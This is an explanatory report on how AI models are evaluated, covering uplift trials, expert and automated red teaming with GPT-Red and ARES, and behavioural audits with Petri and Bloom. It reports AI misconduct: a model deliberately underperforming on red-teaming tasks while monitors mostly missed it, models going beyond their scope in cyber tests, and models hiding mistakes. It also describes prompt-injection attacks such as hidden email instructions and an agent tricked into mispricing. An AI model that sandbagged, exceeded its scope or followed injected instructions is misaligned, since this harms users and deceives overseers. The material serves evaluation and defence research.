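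Small trials rarely provide a reliable estimate of how much a model helps people. In Anthropic's planning trials, people using Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 2.1 times as high as the control group in one trial and 1.5 times as high in another, according to the review by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only the first result was statistically significant. The set-up may have changed between the two trials, but groups this small could produce such a difference by chance. Even small trials were uncommon in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with running one. OpenAI and Meta had run trials for earlier models.

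### What expert red teams do

In biology and chemistry, red teamers spend hours or days working with the model. They ask it for a plan, question the plan's weak points and check the technical claims. Clarke (2026), in *Beyond manual red teaming*, notes that experts sometimes have as little as ten hours to explore an entire area of misuse. Clarke leads AI safety work at Faculty, which tests models for frontier developers.

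A dangerous-sounding plan may be useless, so experts have to judge whether it would work. They look for mistakes that would make it fail and consider whether the supposed attacker could carry it out. They also ask whether the model has contributed anything that a competent person couldn't easily find elsewhere. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the tests on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had trouble telling workable approaches from unworkable ones and preferred complicated solutions to practical ones. A novice or a multiple-choice test would probably miss these weaknesses.

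More than a dozen experts rated how much Mythos Preview would help, and their median rating was 2 out of 4. They found it could save specialists meaningful time but could not consistently produce new insights. The median doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. It would be 2 if all of them had chosen 2, or if half had chosen 1 and half 3, but in the second case a different panel could easily have given a different result.

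Results also vary because experts follow their own instincts. Clarke points out that two people who start from the same question can quickly end up in very different conversations, so some dangers get close attention and others get none. This makes it hard to tell whether a new model is more dangerous than the last or had a more persistent tester. Developers could reduce the problem by keeping some of the same experts from one model to the next and having several of them score the same conversations independently.

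Unlike a trial, a red-teaming exercise usually has no control group. Vaccaro and colleagues object that red-teaming often ends once the model produces something harmful, without showing whether anyone could use that output or could have found it elsewhere. Some exercises combine the two methods. In a trial for Mythos Preview, participants wrote virology protocols with a model's help, and each protocol was scored by its number of critical failures. The average was 4.3 with Mythos Preview, 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and no protocol was complete. Participants did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, which may be another sign that these comparisons are noisy.

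Evaluations need experts most when the threat involves experts. A trial with novices can't show whether a model could replace specialists, which is the concern behind Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. A trial with specialists would be better, but they are harder to recruit, and according to METR's note, success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. For now, developers rely heavily on expert judgement, such as the feasibility scores graders gave reports written with Opus 5.5.

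### How well do the substitutes match people?

Automated question sets are the most common substitute. OpenAI tests whether models can find errors in laboratory protocols and answer questions that depend on practical experience. These tests are quick, but they don't reliably predict what novices can do with a model's help. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but in the laboratory trial, where o3 was one of the available models, AI produced no clear increase in completed work. Question sets were a better guide on the computer-based problems, where strong models did help novices. Even on those problems, the model's own score was often far from the score of the person using it.

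Refusals can also distort these tests. In a pre-release assessment by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, two of the comparison models refused 35% to 90% of the questions in some sets, so SecureBio had to correct their scores before comparing them with the new model's.

Newer tests are closer to real laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 tasks in which agents must interpret raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. This may reveal the kind of bad advice that held back Active Site's participants. But the benchmark doesn't include novices, who might not photograph a failed experiment at all. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

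Another option is to simulate the red teamer, as Faculty and SecureBio did when they built ARES. An expert chooses a topic, and ARES writes opening questions, holds conversations with the model under test and scores each one for features such as accuracy, detail and the model's willingness to help. It then uses the high-scoring conversations to write the next batch of questions. The expert can take over any conversation.

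Seven biology experts from SecureBio tested two models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B, both with ARES and through an ordinary chat window. They generated hundreds of conversations with ARES, compared with a median of five per session by hand. Risk scores were generally higher with ARES, but only the increase in the models' willingness to help was consistently significant. One would expect roughly this result from having more conversations. If a model gives a harmful answer in 1% of conversations, the chance of seeing at least one is about 5% in five conversations and about 87% in 200.

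These results support using ARES to search more widely, but not to replace the experts. Participants found manual work better for creative or highly specific lines of questioning, and Clarke says the system has not yet been proven on models with strong safeguards. ARES is even less of a substitute for an uplift trial, because it simulates an adversary who knows what to ask, and trial participants may not. To replace them, a simulated novice would have to make a real novice's mistakes, such as writing vague prompts or believing a confident wrong answer. Researchers could test this by checking whether simulated novices reproduce the results of a completed trial. Without recruiting anyone, they could also give each new model the questions that past participants asked and see whether its advice had improved.

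AI can also take over some of the scoring. This is easy when a question has a fixed answer, but much harder when the scorer must judge whether a plan is plausible. The experts who used ARES had mixed trust in its scores, and Clarke says the scores need closer calibration against human judgement. Without a published rate of agreement between the two, it is safer to use the scores only to decide which conversations an expert should read first. That would still save a lot of time, since someone running a trial may have to search hundreds of pages of conversation for the point where a model gave bad advice.

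### Should every release wait for a trial?

Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift trials to become as routine as benchmarks. Their case is strong where a safety threshold refers to what people can do, because other methods only estimate that indirectly. Trials can also change experts' opinions. The laboratory result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) who had tried to predict it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that after forecasters saw the result and one another's predictions, their estimates of biological risk fell into a noticeably narrower range.

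The difficulty with these trials is how long they take. Even without preparation and analysis, the laboratory trial's 39 sessions took almost four times as long as the ten business days METR had to test Opus 5.5. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that large trials take months, and propose using the results of past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Developers would then run a trial only as a spot check, or when the predicted uplift was high enough to cause concern. This is a sensible aim, but their review contains only nine published uplift ratios, from different tasks and mostly from small samples, which is far too little data for a reliable formula.

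METR's note suggests a more practical schedule, with large trials about twice a year and benchmarks for each model in between. One trial could cover several models, since most of the cost is fixed, but measuring each model separately would still take more people. In the earlier example, a second model could share the control group but would need another 135 participants. The note also suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear. It urges developers to prepare safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

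Small trials already fit into a release schedule. Anthropic's evaluation of Opus 4.6 in February 2026 included two, along with expert red teaming. Small trials can catch a very large effect, and developers should keep running them for the most serious risks. But a small trial that finds no significant effect is not strong evidence of safety.

A twice-yearly schedule also depends on whether the developer can respond to a bad result. The added risk between trials may be tolerable if the company can still tighten its safeguards. It can't do that once it has published the model's weights, so a company planning to publish them has a much stronger reason to wait for a trial first. Yet Zhang found that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not even said which attackers they are worried about.

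## Can automated attackers replace human security testers?

Stronger safeguards make a capable model safer only if they hold up under attack. Security red-teamers test them by attempting jailbreaks, as a malicious user might, and prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. For example, a person might ask an agent to summarise their email, and one message might contain instructions to forward their bank statements to a stranger. The person may never notice. OpenAI calls resistance to such attacks "a hard, open problem". Developers measure the model's own hacking skills separately.

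### How people attack a model

Developers bring in specialist human attackers for a few weeks and give them close access, as Anthropic did when a METR researcher attacked its internal monitoring. They also run bug bounties, which pay members of the public for each valid flaw they report. Government teams take part too. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers tests of the model's cyber safeguards by the UK's AISI and by outside red-teaming campaigns.

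Much of this work is private, but the security company Gray Swan ran a large public contest in late 2025, sponsored by AISI and several frontier developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts over three weeks to hijack agents built on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. At least some attempts succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

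The prizes came to $40,000, or about 15 cents an attempt and $4.63 for each successful attack. That is cheap, but it leaves out the cost of computing and of the staff who built 41 realistic scenarios, and most entrants presumably won little or nothing. The top 50 entrants did about 88% of the work. Other defences have taken much longer to test. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 paper that reports thousands of hours of red teaming on filters against jailbreaks.

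### How an automated attacker works

An automated attacker does roughly what a contestant does. A person gives it a goal, such as getting an email agent to reveal private data, and says which text it may change. The attacker then works in a loop, much as ARES does in biology. It sends an attempt to the target, reads the reply and uses the score to write the next attempt, until it succeeds or reaches its limit.

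OpenAI wrote that early automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. Developers train more recent attackers specifically for the job, so they learn from one target to the next. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using one to find and fix flaws in a browser agent.

OpenAI's strongest published attacker is GPT-Red, which it announced in July 2026. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe training it against a group of defender models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when it made a defender fail in a valid way, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Once the defenders learned to resist one approach, GPT-Red had to find another. Training against several defenders mattered because attackers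 trained against only one often settled on a narrow set of tricks.

This was an expensive substitute for human labour. The training used about as much computing as OpenAI had spent on the same stage of training for its recent GPT-5 models, making it the largest safety training run any company had published. OpenAI can spread that cost over many later tests, but few outside evaluators could afford to build anything similar.

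### Was 84% against 13% a fair comparison?

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that its automated system found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a replica of Gray Swan's contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers against the same model. The system and the humans worked under quite different conditions.

| | People | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacked | Entrants in a public contest | One model trained to attack |
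| Choice of target | Any of 13 models, with GPT-5.1 added late | GPT-5.1 |
| Feedback | Saw the agent's replies and could ask for a score | Saw the agent's replies and could run code to test many variations |
| Preparation | Whatever skill they brought | A very large training run |
| Scenarios with a working attack | 13% | 84% |

OpenAI took scenarios for which contestants had already written attacks, removed those attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. The contestants were not racing GPT-Red or working as a professional team. They could choose where to spend their time, and nobody had asked them to cover every scenario. They had also made fewer attempts against GPT-5.1, which joined the contest only for its second main wave, than against the other models. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios, but it may have trained against GPT-5.1, since its training opponents included OpenAI's earlier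 models up to GPT-5.5.

Neither the announcement nor the paper gives the number of scenarios in the replica, the hours people spent on GPT-5.1 or the exact calculation behind the 13%. They also don't specify whether GPT-Red had to meet the contest's full standard for success, which in most scenarios required contestants to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. Small differences like this can bias a comparison. In a separate contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), people had to get an agent to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while the automated attacks only had to get it to complete the attacker's.

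The gap is still too large to dismiss. GPT-Red clearly found attacks in many scenarios where contestants had not. But the result doesn't show how GPT-Red would compare with hired experts who had the same time and target and a reason to try every scenario, or which would cost less.

In the same experiment, Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. When it could not try its attacks on the target first, it did about as well as the human contestants. It did much better when it could test and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still. A good part of the machine's advantage over people therefore seems to come from fast trial and error, which developers can get from an ordinary model without training a new one.

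### What the machine does better

The most obvious advantage of automated attackers is volume. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a test by the security firm Dreadnode in which one person using an AI agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours. The target was Llama Scout, a mid-size model from April 2025, and 85% of the attacks succeeded. A full assessment across all types of attack and harm would take longer, but still only days.

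Repeating tests may be even more useful before a release, because each late change to a model or its filters can open a gap that an earlier test could not have found. A company can run an automated attacker overnight after each change, which is easier than bringing back a team of experts every time.

Automation also makes regression tests practical. In a regression test, the developer saves attacks that once worked and runs them again on each new version. Gray Swan tried 2,679 successful attacks from its contest on the 13 original models and two others. A person who spent five minutes on each attack would need about 223 hours to test a single model. One pass may not be enough, because an attack that succeeds once may fail when repeated on the same model.

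An early version of OpenAI's GPT-Red found a class of attack that imitates the target's own reasoning and succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI trained later models to resist it and reports a success rate below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Without a saved set of these attacks, the company would have had trouble measuring the improvement or noticing if a later model became vulnerable again.

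Regression tests replay saved attacks, so they can't show how a model will respond to any others. GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack in the 2025 contest data; the one apparent success was a scoring error. This is good evidence that the old attacks no longer work. But the contestants wrote them for earlier models, and in a new contest they could adapt their methods to GPT-5.6.

The same problem applies to GPT-Red, since OpenAI used its attacks both to train GPT-5.6 and to test it. GPT-5.6 failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the hostile text comes from the user. OpenAI also ran harder tests that placed hostile text in web pages, files and other material. For these, it used particularly strong attacks and kept some kinds of scenario out of training. The model failed on between 11% and just under half of those attacks. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison,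 but they show how much a low failure rate can depend on the choice of attacks. A human team, or an automated attacker from another company, would be a better check than GPT-Red alone.

### Where people are still needed

GPT-Red needs a person to tell it what to attack. When it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, staff gave it a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals. It achieved all three on the real machine, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50. This was impressive because it had to apply what it had learned in the simulation to a live system. But somebody had already worked out that the machine's prices and orders were worth attacking. In a larger system, such as an agent with access to a hospital's email, calendar and records, the hardest part may be finding which combination of access is dangerous.

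Wallace and colleagues similarly write that GPT-Red is not universally better than human red-teamers, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. It had also trained less on images, long conversations and jailbreaks than on prompt injection. The 84% result is therefore weak evidence that it could find a jailbreak that gives a user help with weapons, one of the most serious failures a developer has to rule out.

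An automated attacker also depends on its scorer, because it will learn to produce more of whatever the scorer counts as a success, even if it is harmless. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often exploited ambiguous rules, so the scorer recorded a violation even when the defender had behaved reasonably. For jailbreaks, the researchers had to reject attempts that already contained the harmful material and only asked the defender to translate or reformat it. People had to notice these loopholes in order to close them.

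It is less clear whether machines are worse at inventing new attacks. OpenAI described the attack that imitates a model's reasoning as novel when GPT-Red found it, but contestants were using the same general idea in late 2025. People and GPT-Red apparently found it separately. It had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. In the same contest, one person wrote all the attacks based on a single template, which worked with only small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An automated attacker that makes thousands of variations on a weaker idea may never find a template like that.

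The model running the attacks sometimes refuses because it takes the tester's request to be harmful, Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda of Dreadnode told Help Net Security. A developer can avoid this by using a helpful-only model, but outside testers may not have one. A model could also underperform without refusing, which would be harder to catch. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research such as red-teaming and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

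Developers still pay people to test their models. OpenAI says it will use GPT-Red alongside human and outside testing. Gray Swan held further rounds of its contest in 2026, including one in August, a month after OpenAI announced GPT-Red. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection is sponsoring a three-week bug bounty with other frontier developers, with large prizes for prompt injections against the versions of agents that customers use.

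Testing the finished product matters because the contest and GPT-Red's main experiments left out some of its protections. Gray Swan asked companies to turn off extra filters, and Wallace and colleagues note that leaving out such protections inflated their attack success rates. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of agents using tools, the model stopped 96% of prompt injections by itself and 99.4% with additional safeguards, which cut successful attacks from 40 in every 1,000 to six.

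### Who sorts the findings?

When an automated attacker produces hundreds of successful attacks, someone has to decide which ones matter. Help Net Security gives the example of a dashboard showing 232 critical findings. An expert who spent 15 minutes on each would need 58 hours to check them all, whereas Dreadnode's agent needed three hours to run its attacks.

The expert has to check that an attack worked and then judge how much harm it could do. As in biology red teaming, an answer that sounds dangerous may be useless to a criminal. A prompt injection that changes one calendar entry may look trivial but make a doctor miss an appointment. The harm from the same flaw can also vary greatly between products, depending on what the agent can access.

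AI can do some of this sorting. Dziemian and colleagues used models to tag each submission with the strategies behind it, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. Software grouped these into almost 1,000 clusters, and another model reduced the clusters to a short list. The researchers then inspected the list by hand and settled on 27 strategies. Grouping near-duplicates like this could save experts a lot of time, since they could examine one example of each kind before deciding which others to read, but it doesn't show which kind is most dangerous.

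The expert also needs to know whether the scorer was independent of the attacker. In Dreadnode's test, Kimi 2.5 both wrote the attacks and judged whether they had succeeded. If it had the wrong criteria for harmful help, the same error could affect both the attacks and the scores. Dheekonda confirmed that nobody had formally compared the agent with expert human testers. He said skilled people were still better at long chains of reasoning, new kinds of exploit and deception that depends heavily on context.

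### What it means to find no serious flaw

Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Claude Opus 5.5. There may be none, or the testers may not have looked long enough or in the right places. A short search can easily miss a real weakness. In the contest, about 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, so a tester who made 100 independent attempts at that rate would have had a 61% chance of finding nothing.

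If every attempt fails, there is a simple way to estimate what the search has ruled out. With 95% confidence, and provided that the attempts are independent:

highest plausible success rate ≈ 3 / number of failed attempts

If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, and an attacker who made 1,000 similar attempts could then expect up to ten successes. In Gray Swan's contest, people found no working attack on Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. They made about 12,000 attempts on the model, an average of 324 per scenario. If they had spread their attempts evenly, their failures in those 24 scenarios would rule out only success rates above about 0.9%.

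The number of successful attacks on every model also grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so a longer contest would probably have produced more. Many of the successful attacks were variations on the same idea, but an attack doesn't have to be original to work.

The formula also overstates how much automated searches can find. Ten thousand attempts that are all variations on three ideas reveal very little about a fourth. Dziemian and colleagues point to defences whose original testers had reported no successful attacks, but which researchers later attacked successfully using methods adapted to them. More computing would have helped those testers only if it had led them to try different methods.

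Anthropic used more than one source of evidence for Opus 5.5. It judged the model's cyber safeguards to be about as robust as those on Fable 5.1, for which it had also found no critical-severity jailbreak. The comparison is useful, but if the testers used similar methods on both models, they could have missed the same flaw twice. The temporarily wider safety margin on Opus 5.5's filters also provides some protection against undiscovered jailbreaks.

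Anthropic has searched for prompt injection in several ways. The contents of another of its system cards list outside red-teaming, attackers that adapt to the model's defences and a live bug bounty. Combining methods like this is more convincing than making more attempts with any one of them, because people and machines are likely to miss different things.

To judge a search that found no serious flaws, a reader needs to know how many hours people spent, how many attempts the software made and how many distinct approaches they tried between them. It also matters whether the testers attacked the finished product and what lesser flaws they found, since finding several minor jailbreaks at least shows that the team could find jailbreaks. A developer could measure that ability more directly by planting 20 weaknesses in a test version and counting how many the testers find. If they found only ten,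 the developer would have good reason to keep looking, even if the search of the real model had found nothing.

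## Can AI systems audit and grade another model's behaviour?

A model can misbehave even when nobody is attacking it, for example by deleting a customer's files and then hiding the mistake. To test for this, evaluators need many realistic situations in which the model could go wrong, and someone has to read what it did in each. Doing this by hand takes researchers a lot of time, so developers now use other AI models for much of the work. Anthropic calls its version an automated behavioural audit.

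### How an audit works

Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic launched in October 2025, shows the basic steps. A person first writes a seed instruction, which describes a worrying behaviour and a situation that might trigger it. Someone worried that a model might hide its mistakes could describe a bookkeeping job in which the model accidentally deletes some records, to see whether it tells its employer.

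An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario and plays every part except that of the model under test. It could act as the employer, invent a set of accounts and a tool for editing them and, when the model uses the tool, make up a reply showing that 400 records are gone. Anthropic says the auditor can also change the model's standing instructions, return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else, and write the opening words of the model's next reply.

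A grader model then reads the transcript and scores it for several kinds of bad behaviour. Finally, people read the most interesting transcripts and revise the scenarios. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and outside testers can use it too. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version, which includes more than 170 ready-made seeds. Meridian develops this version with the UK AISI's red team.

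Petri is designed for exploring, but once evaluators know which behaviour worries them, they also want to know how often it happens. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced another Anthropic tool to measure this. A researcher describes one behaviour, and AI models work out what it would look like in practice, write scenarios to provoke it and act them out with the model under test. A grader scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. Bloom's main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

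People still have to check that the scenarios test the right thing. Gupta and colleagues call this the most hands-on phase, because researchers often have to adjust the settings and prompts several times before a full run.

### Scale and cost

Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, including sabotage and going along with users' delusions. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 in total. Designing and generating the tests took a few days. A person who spent 15 minutes reading each conversation would need 4,800 hours, more than two years of full-time work.

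Anthropic's own audit covers more kinds of behaviour. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, each model goes through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 human-written scenarios. The grader scores about 30 aspects of behaviour. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) puts the number of scenarios for Opus 5.5 at roughly 2,000.

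Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the cost of an audit, but it can be roughly estimated from the company's prices. Franzen reports that Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose that in each session the auditor, the grader and the model under test together read 500,000 tokens and write 50,000, all at those prices. A session would cost $3, and 2,300 sessions would cost $6,900. Even with ten times as many tokens per session, the total would be $69,000.

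The handwritten scenarios could easily cost more than the computing. If each took two hours to write at $100 an hour, 1,150 of them would cost $230,000, although Anthropic can reuse them for later models.

### What thousands of runs can rule out

Large numbers of runs are most useful for finding rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, then 100 independent runs have about a 10% chance of revealing it, and 2,300 have about a 90% chance.

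If the behaviour never appears, evaluators can use the same 3/n rule as for failed jailbreaks. A behaviour with rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of never appearing in n independent runs, and this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

| Runs without the behaviour | Highest plausible rate | Cases per million conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 2,300 | 0.13% | 1,300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

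An audit of 2,300 sessions therefore can't show that a behaviour is rarer than one in 10,000. That would take about 30,000 runs in which the behaviour never appears. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a model with millions of users could still misbehave many times a day.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and representative of real use, and runs of invented scenarios may be neither. Suppose Anthropic reached about 30,000 runs by repeating each of its 1,150 scenarios 26 times. If each scenario either always provoked the behaviour or never did, the repeats would add no information, and the limit would be 0.26% instead of 0.01%. In practice, scenarios are less consistent than that, but Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated 50 scenarios five times each. Scenarios that mostly failed to provoke the behaviour gave fairly consistent results, and only those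 with middling scores varied much.

An auditor model's own tendencies also affect the scenarios it writes. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write questions to test for political bias, GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning questions than any other model. Ten thousand scenarios from one auditor may therefore cover a much narrower range than one would expect from so many.

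Audit scenarios are deliberately difficult rather than a random sample of real use, so a model may misbehave more often in an audit than with ordinary customers. It may also behave well throughout the audit and badly in a situation that nobody thought to include. In July 2026, Anthropic compared Opus 5's audit scores with those of other models, including Claude Mythos 5. In the UK AISI's cyber test, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected outsiders in 21% of runs. The behaviour was common in that setting, so evaluators needed the right scenario more than thousands of runs.

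The model may also detect that a scenario is invented. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 36% of Opus 5.5's audit transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made.

### What Bloom's 0.86 measures

An audit's reliability depends on its grader. To test Bloom's grader, Gupta and colleagues hand-scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and had 11 AI models score the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had the highest correlation with the human scores, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.86.

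The 0.86 is a Spearman correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores put the transcripts in the same order, with 1 meaning identical order. It doesn't mean that the grader was right 86% of the time. A grader that scored every transcript exactly two points below the human score would have a perfect correlation, but many transcripts that people scored 7 or 8 would fall below Bloom's threshold. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at the ends of the scale, and their few major disagreements showed no systematic error.

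These results are encouraging, but they come from only 40 transcripts. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.75 to 0.92, and luck probably explains some of the best grader's lead over the other 10. Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. The researchers had also refined the grading instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably gave both an advantage.

Some graders are also more consistent than others. When Gupta and colleagues had models score each of 50 transcripts five times, the Claude models' scores hardly changed, while GPT-5's varied much more. A consistent grader makes results easier to reproduce but can still make the same mistake every time.

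### Reading 293 transcripts instead of 10,000

Suppose an audit produces 10,000 transcripts, and 1% of them contain bad behaviour. A grader catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

If people read only the flagged transcripts, at 15 minutes each, they would spend about 73 hours instead of 2,500, a 97% reduction. The grader is cheap by comparison. At Opus 5.5's prices, grading all the transcripts would cost about $2,200 if it read 50,000 tokens and wrote 1,000 for each one.

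People have to check the flags because about two-thirds are false alarms. That share rises as models improve and bad transcripts become rarer. If only one transcript in 10,000 were bad, the grader would still raise about 200 false alarms.

Finding out how many bad transcripts the grader missed is harder. If people read a random 300 of the 9,707 transcripts it passed, they have an 85% chance of finding none of the five bad ones. By the 3/n rule, finding none in 300 would rule out only a rate above 1%, so the grader could still have missed up to 97 bad transcripts, about as many as it caught. To lower that limit to about ten, people would have to read 3,000 of the passed transcripts and find nothing wrong. They would then have read 3,293 transcripts in all, and the grader would have reduced their reading by 67% instead of 97%.

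A cheaper check is to mix in transcripts that people already know are bad. If the grader catches 190 out of 200, its catch rate is 95%, give or take three points. This works only if the known examples are as hard to spot as the bad transcripts in the actual audit.

Even with an accurate grader, evaluators can also miss bad behaviour by leaving out the transcripts that contain it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained access to real systems during cyber tests. With help from an AI agent, the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while collecting material for METR, it found another set of transcripts with internet access that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident.

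Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 153,000 hours. The new search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is useful evidence, but four incidents are too few to measure precisely what share the search catches. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

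### Why measuring a rate still takes human labels

Developers also want to know how common a behaviour is, for instance to compare a new model with the last one. In the example, the grader flagged 2.93% of transcripts, almost three times the true rate of 1%. Evaluators who know how often the grader makes each kind of error can correct for this:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

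(0.0293 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.01

However, the correction is very sensitive to small mistakes in the assumed error rates. If the evaluators believed the false-alarm rate was 2.5% instead of 2%, they would estimate that only 0.46% of transcripts were bad. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that builds both error rates into the estimate. It notes that most existing systems either treat the grader's output as true or apply rough corrections. Evaluators still need human labels to measure the error rates, which can change from one model to the next.

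Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many of these labels a grader can save. In the method they analyse, the grader scores a large set of outputs and people score a small random sample:

estimate = grader's average on the large set + average of (human score − grader's score) on the small set

The last term removes the grader's bias, whatever its cause. If the grader can score an unlimited number of outputs, the share of human labels it saves is at most ρ², where ρ is the correlation between its scores and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can do better under the same conditions. They also proved that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the grader is no more accurate than the model it is grading, so such a grader can save at most half of the human labels.

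That limit applies to the example, because the grader is right about 98% of the transcripts and the model behaves well in 99% of them. The grader's ρ² is only about 0.30. To measure the 1% rate to within half a percentage point, people would need to read about 1,520 random transcripts without the grader and at least 1,060 with it. The grader therefore reduces reading by at most about 30% when the aim is to measure how common bad transcripts are, compared with 97% when the aim is to find them.

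High agreement with people can therefore be misleading. A grader that passed every transcript would agree with them 99% of the time, more often than the grader in the example, but would never catch any bad behaviour.

A weak grader can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a grader answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models against its own answers. Model A gets those 80 right plus five more, and model B gets those 80 right plus 15 more. The grader marks the extra correct answers as mistakes, so A scores 95% and B scores 85%, although B is better. Dorner and colleagues showed that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when each model gets right every question that the grader gets right.

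Dorner and colleagues' proof of the limit assumes that scores are pass or fail, that people label a random sample, and that the grader is right at least half the time. They found a similar limit for graders that give a probability instead of a verdict, at least with this method of correction. Dividing the outputs into groups before sampling can help somewhat, but in their tests it rarely beat the limit on frontier models. In their main experiments, on a general knowledge test and a set of chatbot comparisons, the saving was often well below half, and it exceeded half only when leading models graded a much weaker one. The models they tested are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models evaluators use.

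The limit may not apply to tasks that are much easier to check than to do. If the grader makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model, it can reduce the number of labels needed by up to 95%. Many coding tasks are this easy to check because the grader can run the program. It is also easy to check whether an agent deleted a file, but deciding whether it misled its user often requires judgement.

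The condition is hard to meet when misbehaviour is rare. If a model behaves badly in 1% of transcripts, the grader's error rate across all transcripts has to be below 1% to escape the limit. If the model behaves badly in one transcript out of 10,000, the error rate has to be below 0.01%. As models become better behaved, the same grader will save less of the human labour needed to measure their behaviour.

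### Can auditors find planted flaws?

Nobody knows the true rate of misbehaviour in a real model, so researchers sometimes plant a flaw and check whether the auditor detects it. Gupta and colleagues gave models secret instructions to behave in ten unusual ways, such as forming inappropriate emotional bonds with users. They ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with the normal version, and hid the instructions from the auditor and the grader.

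Bloom gave clearly higher scores to the altered model for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the normal model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

This is good evidence that Bloom can measure a behaviour once someone has described it, but before a release, evaluators often don't know what to look for. The secret instructions may also have produced more obvious flaws than a model would pick up by accident in training, and researchers had a normal version for comparison. With only ten behaviours tested, nine successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

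The choice of auditor made a large difference. In a follow-up test, Gupta and colleagues had four auditor models act out the same scenarios. For one planted behaviour, which they call "increasing pep", the altered and normal models' scores differed by only one point when GPT-5 was the auditor, but by about six points with the other auditors. A team that used only GPT-5 could easily have missed the behaviour.

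In a harder test, researchers would tell the auditor only that the model might have a flaw. Some of the models should have no planted flaw, because otherwise an auditor that reports a problem in every model would get a perfect score. Human investigators could audit the same models for comparison.

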